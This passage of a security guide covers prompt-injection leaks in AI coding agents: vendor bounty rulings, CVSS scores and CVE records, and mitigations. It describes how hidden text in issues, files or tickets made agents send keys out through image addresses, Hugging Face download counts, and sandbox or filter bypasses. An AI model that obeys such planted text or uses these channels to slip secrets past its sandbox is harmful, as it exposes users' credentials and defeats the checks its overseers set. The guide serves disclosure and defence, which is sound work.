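Piao and colleagues also compared vendors' rules with the problems that actually occur. They took 1,130 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and linked 320 of them to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these, failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, misinformation 15% and breaches of privacy 11%. Vendors' policies, however, concentrate on technical flaws and often exclude harmful content.

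This mismatch is real, but the small share of privacy cases in the database is no reason to think that leaks from coding agents are rare. The database relies on press coverage and public submissions, as Piao and colleagues acknowledge, so a leak won't appear in it if the developer quietly replaces the stolen key. Their copy also ends in December 2024, before researchers reported most of the leaks in coding agents.

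The study compared vendors' policies with 260 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024, and found that researchers, like vendors, concentrate on technical flaws. But vendors can be slow to adapt. Researchers published the first attack for copying a model through its answers in 2016, and no vendor stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Vendors took up prompt injection much sooner. Asana, which makes project-management software, accepted reports of it in 2020, before most people had heard of the problem. Of the AI mentions in policies, 70% date from 2023 and 2024, compared with about 45% of the incidents and papers. Many vendors therefore wrote their rules in a hurry after the problems had become well known.

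### Six vendors' rules

The next table lists the positions that Piao and colleagues found in six vendors' policies up to August 2025, with a check that each position suggests for someone reporting a leak. More than fifteen companies changed their AI rules in the first eight months of that year, so anyone reporting a leak should check the vendor's live policy page.

| Vendor | Position on AI reports, up to August 2025 | What to check before reporting |
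|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Actively sought reports of safety concerns about Claude | Whether the leak belongs under product security or model safety |
| OpenAI | Considered model security issues unsuitable for a bounty, because it could not fix them directly | Whether a change to the product would stop the leak |
| Microsoft | Had a separate severity table for AI flaws and updated its AI rules more than any other vendor | Which severity category fits, and the date of the rules |
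| GitHub | Excluded some issues as a low risk accepted for the sake of usability | Whether GitHub has already accepted this risk |
| Amazon | Excluded some issues as matters of responsible AI use without a clear security impact | Whether the report shows a secret reaching an outsider |
| Cursor | Did not mention AI | The general rules on exposed data, and Cursor's past advisories |

Researchers most need to prepare for OpenAI's argument. If a report shows only that the model obeyed a stranger, the vendor may reply that there is nothing to patch. Showing the channel through which data leaves as well gives the vendor something it can change.

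### Three awards for the same kind of leak

Vendors can judge the same pattern of attack very differently. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, reported one such pattern to Anthropic, Google and GitHub, working with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on the Google and GitHub cases. The affected agents run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts jobs automatically when something happens in a project, for example when a stranger proposes a change. Text from the stranger could make the agent publish the project's keys on GitHub itself. The awards and replies are from Guan's own account, *Comment and Control* (2026), and the dates are from BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*.

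| Product | Reported | Award | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | 17 October 2025 | $100 | Critical, but the product is not designed to withstand injection |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | 29 October 2025 | $1,337 | Accepted |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | 8 February 2026 | $500 | A known limitation of the design |

Anthropic scored the leak 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS but paid $100 for it, the least of the three vendors. CVSS estimates how bad an attack could be, while a bounty reflects what the vendor wants to encourage people to look for, so the small payment doesn't mean the problem was trivial. Anthropic may have paid little because it did not intend to make this product safe for strangers' text. Its documentation advises customers to use the tool only on trusted changes and to require a maintainer's approval before it runs on outsiders' work. This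 explanation is a guess, since Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reports that none of the three vendors answered her questions.

Besides issuing a warning, Anthropic blocked the command Guan had used, but Guan says an attacker can get the same information another way. According to Lyons, Guan had first shown only that he could get the agent to run a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether he could steal something more sensitive, such as an access token, and he then showed that he could.

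It is hard to tell which reward rules Google used to set the $1,337 bounty. The amount appears in three cells of its older reward grid, including the cell for medium impact and medium probability, but Guan reported the leak after the new AI program had opened. The new program's maximum reward for data exfiltration is far higher, even in the third tier.

GitHub at first closed the report as "Informative". It called the leak a known issue without significant security risk, but also said it couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code, which contained a filter meant to keep keys away from the commands the agent ran. He had got around that filter, so he could show that a protection GitHub had built was failing. GitHub then reopened the report.

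GitHub described the $500 it paid as thanks for a thoughtful submission, and said it was exploring ways to restrict the exposure further. BestHub's timeline lists a deployed fix on 4 March 2026, but GitHub did not confirm one in the statement Guan quotes. On this evidence, customers should treat the leak as a known issue, even though GitHub paid for the report. None of the three vendors had issued a CVE or public advisory by the time Guan published in April 2026.

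### Rulings that change

Anthropic reversed its decision faster on a report from Rehberger. On 25 October 2025 he reported that a prompt injection could make Claude upload a user's data to an outsider's Anthropic account through Anthropic's file interface for developers. Claude's sandbox restricted network access but allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, so the upload went through. By Rehberger's account, Anthropic closed the report as out of scope within about an hour, treating it as a model safety issue. On 30 October it told him that leaks of this kind were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

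Anthropic's rules presumably didn't change in those five days. Someone had taken the report to be about Claude following hostile instructions, when it was about a user's data arriving in a stranger's account. Anthropic was also handling Guan's report that month and later paid for it. So an "out of scope" reply that arrives within an hour mainly shows how one employee classified the report, and a researcher should contest it before treating it as the vendor's policy.

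### What the wording can't show about conduct

A vendor's policy can be a poor guide to how it handles reports. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI in 2025, yet Cursor called its diagram leak fixed seven days after Rehberger reported it. Piao and colleagues also cite Cursor as a vendor that repairs injection flaws even though its policy doesn't mention AI. They place Google among the nine vendors that most actively support AI reports, but its leak in Jules was still not fully mitigated after 84 days. These are only two cases, and vendors with better policies probably do handle reports better on average. But the study measured policy documents, which don't show whether anyone monitors the inbox, how triage staff interpret a vague category, or whether the product team does anything once the bounty is paid.

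The wording is also incomplete. Ten companies in the study ran private programs whose scope only invited researchers could see. The wording doesn't show how quickly companies actually replied either, although 65% of the policies that mentioned AI included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others.

Figures on results are more informative, where a vendor publishes them. Google received over 140 reports about generative AI in its program's first year, and about one in six led the product team to make a change. Google says that rate is similar across all its programs. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that AI reports weren't much less likely than others to lead to a change. Payment totals are a weaker guide to how ordinary reports are treated. Google paid a little over $50,000 for AI reports in that first year, but over $400,000 at one invitation-only event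 in Tokyo in April 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. A researcher who works alone and reports a leak through the public form shouldn't expect the treatment that invited guests receive.

### Showing a leak and not just a misbehaving model

Suppose a researcher finds that a comment in a downloaded project makes an agent put a key into an image address. If the report begins "the model ignores its instructions when it reads this file", that is true, but the report is likely to go to whoever handles model behaviour. The researcher could instead begin with "opening a stranger's project sends the user's key to an outside server without asking", which presents the event as unauthorised access to data. The researcher then has to prove that claim in the rest of the report.

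The strongest proof uses two identities. The researcher plants the comment as the attacker, then opens the project as the victim, with a worthless key already in the settings. The attacker's server log should then contain that exact key. Without the log, a reviewer may suspect that the model hallucinated the transfer or the key, and hallucinations are out of scope almost everywhere. Both identities must belong to the researcher because Google's older rules forbid any attempt to access other people's data, as most programs would.

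Repeating the test without the comment also helps. If the victim makes the same request and no key leaks, the comment caused the leak. The report should give the number of attempts and successes with and without the comment, the product version, the model, the date and every relevant setting.

The report should document the victim's side just as carefully. A recording or screenshots should show what the developer asked for, what appeared on the screen, and whether the agent requested approval. The report should also include the exact wording of any approval request and proof that any restriction meant to stop the leak was switched on.

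The report should end with a change to the product that would have stopped the leak even if the model had followed every instruction in the comment. In this example, blocking images from unknown addresses would have stopped it. The vendor may choose a different fix, but it can no longer reply that only a better model would help. The report can be short. In its older rules, Google asks reporters to be succinct, and its staff would rather have a brief working demonstration than a video explaining what might happen.

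## Checking that a fix was published and has held

Cursor fixed its diagram leak in July 2025 and had to fix it again that autumn. Anyone who checked in August would have found a public record of the fix and a version number listed as safe, with no reason to doubt either. A customer who relies on a fix therefore has to check what the vendor published about it, then check again some months later. Most of this checking can be done with five lookups.

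1. Find the advisory, which is the vendor's public notice of the flaw, or the CVE record. Check which product it covers, because a vendor may file a flaw under a component that customers have never heard of.
2. Compare the affected and fixed versions with the version on each developer's machine.
3. Read the severity score together with the inputs behind it.
4. Find the changelog entry for the fixed version and see whether it mentions a security change.
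5. Search for later reports by product and channel, such as "Cursor" and "image". A search for the old CVE number can miss them, because a later flaw gets a new number.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an advisory about a leak in Claude Code, makes the first two steps easy. It describes how data could leak, lists 2.1.163 as the first safe version, and notes that users with automatic updates already have the fix.

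Version numbers can still mislead, because one vendor may number several related products separately. In January 2026 the researcher RyotaK reported a leak in the Claude Code add-on for GitHub Actions. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*, Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days and hardened the add-on further through the spring, and the patches are in version 1.0.94. Claude Code had reached 2.1 by then, so a customer who compares its version number with 1.0.94 will wrongly conclude that an old add-on is safe.

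### One leak, two scores

GitHub assigned the CVE for Cursor's diagram leak and scored its severity at 4.4, or "medium", according to MITRE's record. The US government's National Vulnerability Database scored the same leak at 7.5, or "high", according to a page from Intruder, a security company that republishes vulnerability data. Many companies patch "high" flaws within days and leave "medium" ones for the next routine update, so the rating can determine how long a leak stays open.

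Both scores come from version 3.1 of CVSS. It adds a number for the harm an attack does to a number for how easy the attack is, and rounds the sum up to the next tenth. GitHub and the NVD both treated the harm as confined to the vulnerable product, and for such flaws the formulas are:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. GitHub and the NVD agreed that an attacker could read secrets but could not alter data or stop the program, so C is 0.56 and I and A are zero. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 in both calculations. The other four inputs describe how an attacker gains access.

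| Input | GitHub | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network, 0.85 | Network, 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | High, 0.44 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | High, 0.27 | None, 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| Exploitability | 0.706 | 3.887 |
| Exploitability plus impact | 4.301 | 7.482 |
| Score, rounded up | 4.4 | 7.5 |

The whole gap comes from the ratings for complexity and privileges, and privileges account for more of it. In GitHub's calculation, changing only the complexity rating raises the score from 4.4 to 4.9, while changing only the privileges rating raises it to 5.9.

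A rating of "high" privileges means that the attacker already has something like an administrator's rights over the product. GitHub gave no reason for that choice in its record, and it is hard to think of a good one, since the attacker in Rehberger's demonstration was a stranger who had written a comment in a file. GitHub seems to have changed its mind by October 2025, when it scored Cursor's second diagram leak. GCVE's *Cursor* (2025), an entry in a European vulnerability database, shows that GitHub kept every other input the same and set the privileges to "none", which gives a score of 5.9.

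### Where the injection goes in the formula

The disagreement about complexity is harder to settle. CVSS has no input for an attack that works only if a language model first obeys a stranger's text, so whoever scores the leak has to fit that condition in somewhere. For a leak that exposes secrets and needs no privileges, the choice changes the score like this:

| How the scorer treats the injection | Inputs | CVSS 3.1 score |
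|---|---|---|
| Assume that it succeeds | Low complexity, no user interaction | 7.5 |
| Treat it as a condition the attacker doesn't control | High complexity, no user interaction | 5.9 |
| Treat it as needing an action by the victim | Low complexity, user interaction | 6.5 |
| Treat it as both | High complexity, user interaction | 5.3 |

The NVD's approach to Cursor has some merit, because an attacker can keep trying until a model follows the instructions. GitHub could answer that the attacker doesn't choose the model or the settings, and that some attempts fail.

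Scoring a leak as requiring an action by the victim seems most accurate when a person operates the agent, because nothing happens until a developer opens the project and asks for something. GitLab's page scores the 2026 Claude Code leak this way, at 6.5. But an agent in GitHub Actions may start by itself whenever a stranger opens an issue, without any action by the victim, and 7.5 is more accurate for that use. A customer who knows how its developers run the agent can therefore choose a better score than either database gives.

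Version 4.0 of CVSS handles this somewhat better. It separates the difficulty of getting past a product's defences from the circumstances an attack depends on. It also has a "passive" grade for victims who do something ordinary without knowing that it helps an attacker, which describes a developer who asks an agent to explain a file quite well. According to Intruder, GitHub scored the same Claude Code leak 6.0 under version 4.0.

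The NVD gave that leak 9.1, which is "critical". It assumed no user interaction and also counted a high loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter data. The published description mentions only data getting out, so the integrity rating is hard to justify. Without it, the NVD's inputs give 7.5, as they did for Cursor. (A social media post on Intruder's page gives the leak a 10, but other coverage attaches that score to a flaw in Google's Gemini CLI.)

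Vendors' own ratings are no more uniform. Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the company rated Guan's attack on its security reviewer 9.3, then 9.4. All of these flaws began with an injection. A score is more useful if the customer can see its inputs, since a "medium" for a flaw that requires administrator's rights means something quite different from a "medium" for one that requires a developer to open a file.

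None of these scores measures whether criminals are using the leak, but the Cursor records include a separate assessment of that by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It noted no known exploitation of either diagram leak when GitHub published them. A statistical forecast on GCVE, dated 23 October 2026, puts the chance of somebody exploiting the second leak in the following month at about 0.3%. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because a leak through an image request leaves little trace on the victim's side and so would often go unreported.

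### Cursor's second fix

GitHub published CVE-2025-61589 on 3 October 2025, two months after the CVE for Cursor's first diagram leak. It covers Cursor 1.6 and all earlier versions, so even customers who had promptly installed 1.3 remained exposed until they installed 1.7.

The descriptions of the two leaks are almost identical, except that the second record refers to "additional bypasses" that the first fix did not cover. It doesn't describe them, so a customer can't tell whether Cursor blocked one way of writing an image into a diagram and missed others, or made a different mistake. Neither record includes what Cursor changed. If Cursor had announced that diagrams no longer load external content, an outsider could have tested that claim in August.

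The records are also poorly connected. The first record, last updated on 4 August 2025, has no link to the second. The second links to the first advisory, but the NVD has tagged that link "Not Applicable", even though the description cites it. GitHub filed the first leak as a forged server request and the second as an exposure of sensitive information, so a search by type of weakness would find only one of them.

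The severity scores make this problem worse. The NVD scored the first leak 7.5, which is "high", and scanning tools repeated that rating, as Tenable's *CVE-2025-54132* does. GCVE's copy of the NVD entry for the second leak, last modified on 19 October 2026, contains only GitHub's score of 5.9. A company that gets alerts only for "high" flaws would have heard about the first fix, which missed some routes, but not about the second, which closed them.

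Searching by CVE number can also turn up a different product. According to a copy of Microsoft's entry on RedGem, Microsoft listed the first Cursor CVE against its own editor, Visual Studio, because Visual Studio updates included changes to Mermaid, the diagram software, that addressed the leak. People who use Visual Studio need Microsoft's version number rather than Cursor's 1.3.

### Another list of safe things in Claude Code

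In 2025 Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running domain-name lookups without approval. On 17 June 2026 GitLab listed CVE-2026-54316, which concerns web addresses that Claude Code could fetch without approval. These included all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models and other files. An attacker could publish files there and use an injection to make the agent request the ones that encoded a secret. Hugging Face counts such requests as downloads, so the attacker could work out the secret from the files' download counts. A setting that restricts which tools the agent may use didn't stop these requests.

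The new leak didn't use the lookup commands, so it doesn't mean that the 2025 fix failed. But the affected versions start at 0.2.54, and Anthropic fixed the lookups later, in 1.0.4, so Hugging Face was already on the list of approved sites when Anthropic corrected the list of approved commands. Reviewing every such list at that point might have found the problem, although this channel is far less obvious than a domain-name lookup, and a reviewer could easily have approved a reputable site.

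Customers checking Cursor's fix needed to look for other ways to load an image in a diagram, while those checking Anthropic's needed to look for any other action that Claude Code takes without asking. A customer who searches only for the original channel will miss a leak like the one through Hugging Face.

### Two sandbox repairs that few users heard about

Claude Code's sandbox filters outgoing traffic and blocks any address the user hasn't approved. Within about five months, researchers found two flaws in it that let traffic bypass limits the user had set.

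The first flaw affected people who had approved no addresses. They expected the sandbox to block everything, but it allowed everything. Anthropic fixed this in an update to Claude Code on 26 November 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), listed on 4 December, files the flaw under sandbox-runtime, the library that contains the sandbox, and credits a GitHub user called bendrucker with the report. Guan had reported it too. He asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code, but Anthropic refused because the root cause was in the library. He also says that the fixed version's changelog entry mentioned only a change to how domain names are looked up.

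Anthropic's reason is fair but incomplete. One flaw in one piece of code normally gets one CVE number, and other programs that use the library also need the notice. But someone who looks up Claude Code by name won't find that number, and many of its users don't know the library exists. Anthropic could have kept the single CVE and published a short notice for Claude Code that pointed to it.

The score made the notice even easier to overlook. GitLab's page gives 2.3, or "low", assuming that the attacker needs local access and high privileges and that only a little confidential data is at risk. CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), a copy of the advisory from Luxembourg's incident response centre, also rates the loss of confidentiality as low. That is a strange rating for a sandbox that lets code contact any server. Rating the loss as high and changing nothing else would give 4.4. The NVD could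 have offered a second opinion, but it is not prioritising this record for further analysis, according to its notice, copied in ThreatCluster's *CVE-2025-66479*.

The second flaw affected people who had used a wildcard to approve a group of addresses. The filter and the operating system could read a specially made name differently, so the filter approved a connection that went to a different address. Guan reported this on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports his complaint that the flaw had no CVE and wasn't mentioned in the release notes.

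Anthropic replied that its own security team had found the flaw first. It said it had put the fix in the library's public code on 27 March and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that "anyone can view" the change. Guan told her that he didn't dispute the timeline. He objected that a limit users had configured had failed and nobody had told them.

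Anthropic's dates show that it didn't sit on a researcher's report, but they don't help a customer who had keys inside the sandbox that winter and never reads the library's code. Guan advises anyone who used wildcards on a machine with credentials to treat the whole period, about five and a half months, as a possible leak. That advice is cautious, since neither SecurityWeek nor Lyons reports any theft through the flaw, but customers can't decide whether to follow it unless they know about the flaw.

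Anthropic names 2.1.88 as the safe version, while Guan describes the flaw as present until 2.1.90. A customer who requires 2.1.90 or later has the fix by either account.

| Flaw | First safe version | Public notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, image in a diagram | 1.3, later found incomplete | CVE, 1 August 2025 |
| Cursor, image in a diagram by other routes | 1.7 | CVE, 3 October 2025 |
| Claude Code sandbox, no approved addresses | Library 0.0.16 | CVE for the library only, listed 4 December 2025 |
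| Claude Code sandbox, wildcard addresses | 2.1.88 or 2.1.90 | No CVE or advisory as of 20 May 2026 |
| Claude Code, requests to Hugging Face | 2.1.163 | CVE, listed 17 June 2026 |

Anthropic has written openly about some of its mistakes. On 30 May 2026, Willison (2026) praised its newly published overview of its sandboxes, which included risks Anthropic had missed, among them the upload to an outsider's account that Rehberger had reported. Such an overview helps people who design these systems, but it is much less useful to somebody checking two hundred laptops, because no scanning tool can match it to an installed version.

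### What three vendors changed after the Novee findings

The leak through Hugging Face was part of a larger set of findings that Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented in full at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Meged tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own GitHub projects with the default settings, so the vendors could not blame a customer's configuration. A stranger could start each attack by opening a single GitHub issue.

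*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes three flaws that a researcher, Meged, found in the Claude Code add-on for GitHub Actions. The first let him bypass 23 separate checks on commands and run code. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command shell, but he got secrets out through commands that could only read files, which the agent ran without asking. After Anthropic fixed that too, he got secrets out through download counts.

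As with Cursor, the vendor closed the route it had been shown and the researcher then found another. This is also how a good disclosure process works, because Anthropic kept making repairs while Meged kept testing. Underhill (2026) writes in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned CVE-2026-54316. The CVE's description covers only the download counts, so a customer who read the CVE alone would see one flaw and one repair, and wouldn't learn that earlier restrictions had failed.

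Google rated the severity of the flaw in Gemini CLI 10 out of 10. The agent removed keys from the environment of the commands it ran, but those commands could still read the keys from the program that started them. Google redesigned how the agent decides what to trust when it runs unattended. Underhill calls this a breaking change, meaning that existing setups may stop working until their owners adjust them. A failure would be inconvenient, but it would alert the owners to the change.

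OpenAI's fix is the easiest to misread because it covers only OpenAI's own project. That project ran Codex in two passes that shared a workspace. In the first pass, an attacker could write to an instruction file, which the second, more powerful pass then treated as trustworthy. OpenAI split the passes into isolated jobs and documented the file as untrusted input. Witts writes that all the vulnerabilities "have been patched", which is true of OpenAI's project, but Underhill notes that organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed. No new version will separate their jobs for them, so they have to make the same change themselves.

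The second lookup, for a fixed version, can return nothing even when the vendor has made a repair. Before deciding that nothing has changed, or that everything is safe, a customer should find out where the vendor made the repair. It may be in the product, in the vendor's own setup, or only in the documentation, as when Anthropic updated its advice after Guan's attack on its security reviewer.

### Whether a missing CVE matters

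Large companies run scanners that compare installed software with published advisories, and they rarely read release notes for every tool. GitLab advertises its own scanner, which checks for "disclosed vulnerabilities", on the same page as the Claude Code advisory. If a vendor doesn't disclose a vulnerability, the scanner can't flag it, so the company gets no prompt to upgrade or to replace keys that may have leaked.

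The case against issuing a CVE is strongest for a hosted service such as Copilot Chat. People use a CVE to find out what to update, and GitHub's fix didn't require users to update anything. Installed products that update automatically also leave users with less to do. Vendors find and fix many weaknesses themselves, and a CVE for each would add to the records that the NVD already can't analyse in full. Publishing the details early can also help attackers find people who haven't updated.

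These arguments are weaker for Claude Code, because it runs on the developer's own machine and some customers update it by hand. Anthropic evidently accepts that this matters, because its notice about the Hugging Face leak tells those customers to install the latest version, even though everyone else had already received the fix automatically. The wildcard flaw reached users in the same way but got no such notice. Perhaps Anthropic treats flaws found by its own staff differently from those reported by outsiders, but an attacker could have used either kind.

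Guan told Lyons that vendors could reasonably issue CVEs or not, "but the advisory is a must". An advisory seems the right minimum. For a hosted service, a dated notice would do if it described the data at risk, the period of exposure and anything customers should replace. For an installed product, a CVE under the product's own name is worth the small extra effort, because scanners check for CVEs listed under that name.

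A customer can test a security boundary even if the vendor publishes no notice. For Claude Code's sandbox, the customer can approve no addresses, have the agent contact a harmless server the customer owns, and check the server's log for the request. This test would have revealed the first sandbox flaw immediately but missed the second, which required a wildcard and a specially made name. After each major update, the customer should therefore also repeat any test the researcher has published, using a project that contains no real keys.

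## Handling a leak the vendor leaves to the customer

A team can't repair its vendor's product, but it can control what the agent reads, holds and contacts. A theft requires secrets the agent can reach, untrusted content it reads and an outbound channel, so the team can list all three and remove or narrow at least one. Willison considers outbound channels generally the easiest to remove, which is true for an agent that can work offline. If the agent needs the internet, using keys with fewer permissions is often more dependable than restricting its connections, because an attacker may still be able to upload stolen data to an approved address. If outsiders could already have used the leak, the team should replace its keys first.

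### The three lists

The list of secrets has to cover the whole machine, because agents can often read far beyond the project. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, commands can still read most of the computer by default. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says this includes the files that hold Amazon cloud keys and SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers. Commands also inherit any credentials in the environment variables. Cursor's desktop sandbox also leaves the SSH folder readable by default, according to its *sandbox.json reference*.

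Untrusted content can arrive through a system that looks internal. In a demonstration by Zenity Labs, which Willison described in August 2025, a customer's support email automatically became a ticket in the company's Jira, and Cursor followed the instructions in the ticket. Configuration files can also be untrusted. Maher (2026), in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, summarises research by the monitoring company Datadog in which a project's settings ran code in Codex and Claude Code after the developer had trusted the project but before the first prompt.

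The team should write down which setting controls each outbound channel. The allowlist in Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't limit the web-fetching tool or MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other services. Similarly, GitHub applies the firewall around its Copilot cloud agent to commands the agent runs, but not to MCP servers or the steps that prepare the machine.

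### Seven measures compared

| Measure | What it stops | Cost in work | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network restriction outside the agent | Requests to addresses not on the list | Trial and error to find what builds need, then upkeep | An approved address accepts a stranger's data |
| Isolated machine | Access to keys elsewhere on the developer's computer | Setup for each project | The project folder itself contains keys |
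| Short-lived or low-privilege credentials | Much of the damage after a theft | Changes to accounts and scripts | The thief acts at once, or an old key remains |
| Spending limit | A large bill | Minutes per account | The key still opens private data |
| No image loading | Leaks through image addresses | Little, if the product has a setting | The agent uses another channel |
| Manual approval | Actions the user recognises as wrong | An interruption each time | The user stops reading, or the prompt omits the destination |
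| Dropping the product | Future leaks through it | Moving to another tool | Stolen keys still work, and the new tool may leak too |

### Network restrictions and their defaults

Hosted agents run on the vendor's machines, and their defaults vary widely. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex has no internet access by default while it works on a hosted task. Cursor's *Security & Network* describes hosted agents that can contact any address and run every terminal command without asking, and warns that an injection could make them upload code. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* lists permissive defaults for Antigravity, even in the company-wide settings.

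| Product | Default | What the default leaves open | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, hosted | No internet for the agent | Setup scripts have full access | OpenAI |
| Copilot cloud agent | Firewall with an allowlist | MCP servers and setup steps | GitHub |
| Claude Code, hosted | Package sites and other listed domains | GitHub and MCP traffic bypass the list | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, local | Sandbox off | Any address that a permitted command contacts | Anthropic |
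| Cursor, hosted | Any address | All network channels | Cursor |
| Cursor, desktop sandbox | Network denied | SSH keys stay readable | Cursor |
| Devin | No restriction until someone applies a profile | All network channels | Cognition |
| Antigravity, company settings | Commands run without review, sandbox off | Shell commands | Google Cloud |

The entries for Claude Code and for Cursor's desktop sandbox were current in October or November 2026. The other vendors' pages are undated, so a team should check them again before relying on them.

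Once a customer restricts the agent's network access, the allowlist becomes the weak point. OpenAI's preset list for Codex includes github.com, google.com and azure.com. OpenAI also lets customers limit the agent to read-only requests, but these can still leak data. In January 2026, as Willison reported, a prompt injection in the email app Superhuman leaked messages by loading an image from an approved Google address. Google Forms, which is hosted at that address, stores data sent in an ordinary read request. Cursor warns customers not to approve Amazon's storage addresses with a wildcard, because the wildcard covers every customer's storage in the region. Anthropic gives a similar warning about github.com. The safest entry is an exact host that only the team can write to.

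A team should also find out who can loosen the restriction. On Cursor's hosted agents, a user's own network setting overrides the team's default, and only Enterprise customers can lock the default to prevent this. Since April 2026, administrators of GitHub's Copilot cloud agent have been able to enforce the firewall across a whole organisation (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026), but by default it is still set separately for each repository. Devin's profiles can be mandatory, but after a change, a running session keeps its old restrictions until it next wakes.

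A less obvious weakness of Claude Code is that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. The retry needs no approval if the user has created a rule that always allows that command. Anthropic offers a strict mode that turns off these retries, a setting that stops the program from starting without its sandbox, and another that blocks unlisted addresses instead of asking the user to approve them. A team that relies on the sandbox needs all three, plus separate rules for page fetching. However, Docker and most database drivers don't work inside the sandbox, so developers will want to exempt them, and an exempted command runs with the user's full access.

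### Keeping valuable keys out of reach

Maher advises opening unfamiliar projects in disposable environments without sensitive credentials. Docker sells a version of this. Its *Default security posture* describes a sandbox that blocks web requests unless a rule allows them. The sandbox also blocks domain-name lookups, the channel used in the Claude Code and Amazon Q leaks. But the agent works directly on the developer's project folder, so a key saved there is still exposed. The "Balanced" preset described in Docker's *Policies* also allows requests to code hosts and common cloud services, which brings back the allowlist problem.

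Some products now let an agent use a key without seeing it. In hosted Claude Code, Anthropic can add a key to a request after the request leaves the agent's machine. A prompt injection could still misuse the service while the agent is running, but it couldn't copy the key for later use. The local version can give commands a placeholder instead of the key. It protects only the files and variables the customer lists, and if a search pattern fails to find the secret in a file, commands can read the real file by default. Cursor can hide secrets from the model and reject commits that contain them, but it describes this as protection against accidental exposure.

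When the agent must hold a usable key, Willison recommends one for a non-production account with a strict spending limit. This takes little effort and limits the damage whichever channel the attacker finds.

Images need a separate check because restricting the agent's machine may not stop them from loading, as with Devin's chat. If the product has no setting to prevent that, a team can use the agent from a plain terminal or block unknown image addresses on its own network.

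Manual approval is the weakest measure for a team that runs many tasks, and it can undo stronger ones. In a request on Cursor's forum, *Clarifying the relationship between sandbox.json and required_permissions*, a customer who had denied all network access found that the agent could still ask the user for it, so one careless click could restore access.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Ten developers share one hosted agent with internet access. Its environment holds three credentials: a production cloud key, whose theft would cost $200,000, a code-host token ($60,000) and a key for a paid service ($10,000). Each developer gives the agent 200 tasks a year. One task in 1,000 contains hostile text, and one hostile text in 20 leads to the theft of all three credentials. That gives 10 × 200 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 20 = 0.1 thefts a year, so the expected loss is 0.1 × $270,000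 = $27,000 a year.

The team adds four measures in turn:

| Measure added | Cost of one theft | Thefts a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $270,000 | 0.1 | $27,000 |
| $1,000 spending limit on the paid service | $261,000 | 0.1 | $26,100 |
| Test-account key replaces the production key (loss falls to $5,000) | $66,000 | 0.1 | $6,600 |
| Code-host token covers one project and expires in an hour (loss falls to $15,000) | $21,000 | 0.1 | $2,100 |
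| Network allowlist stops four thefts in five | $21,000 | 0.02 | $420 |

Adopting only the allowlist would reduce the team's expected loss to $5,400, while replacing only the production key would reduce it to $7,500. But with the allowlist alone, a single theft would still cost $270,000, and the "four in five" estimate assumes that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who knows of an approved site that accepts uploads will use it every time.

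With all four measures in place, twice as much hostile text would raise the expected loss from $420 to $840. An allowlist that stopped nothing would raise it to $2,100. A forgotten copy of the production key in the agent's environment would raise it to $4,420, and the cost of one theft to $221,000. The estimate therefore depends most on the list of secrets being complete. The rate of successful attacks is more uncertain and could be wrong by a factor of ten, but that error would change every row by the same factor, so it wouldn't change which measure to take first.

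### Recording an accepted risk

Some risk remains after any of these measures, and someone has to accept it by name. The invented team's record might read:

- Risk: an injection can send project code and the test keys to the code host, which the vendor doesn't let customers block.
- Owner: the head of engineering, who can switch the agent off.
- Reason: the agent needs the code host, and one theft should cost no more than about $21,000.
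- Evidence: the vendor's reply, the product version, the settings and the result of a harmless test, all dated.
- Review date: 1 March 2027.
- Reopen early if: the vendor adds a feature that contacts outside services, changes a default or reclassifies the leak, or if anyone gives the agent a new key.

The owner should be someone who can act on the decision, because a security analyst who can't stop the agent can only report that the risk has grown.

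Some changes justify reopening a record. In version 2.1.271 of Claude Code, Anthropic let the agent propose extra addresses for a single command in "auto mode", where another model, not the user, reviews the proposal. A team that had accepted the risk because a person approved every new address would need to decide again. Settings can also turn out to be weaker than the record assumes. Before version 2.1.285, a downloaded project could turn the unsandboxed retries back on after a user had switched them off. A vendor may also change its view quickly. Anthropic reversed its "out of scope" ruling within five days.

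### Questions to ask before buying

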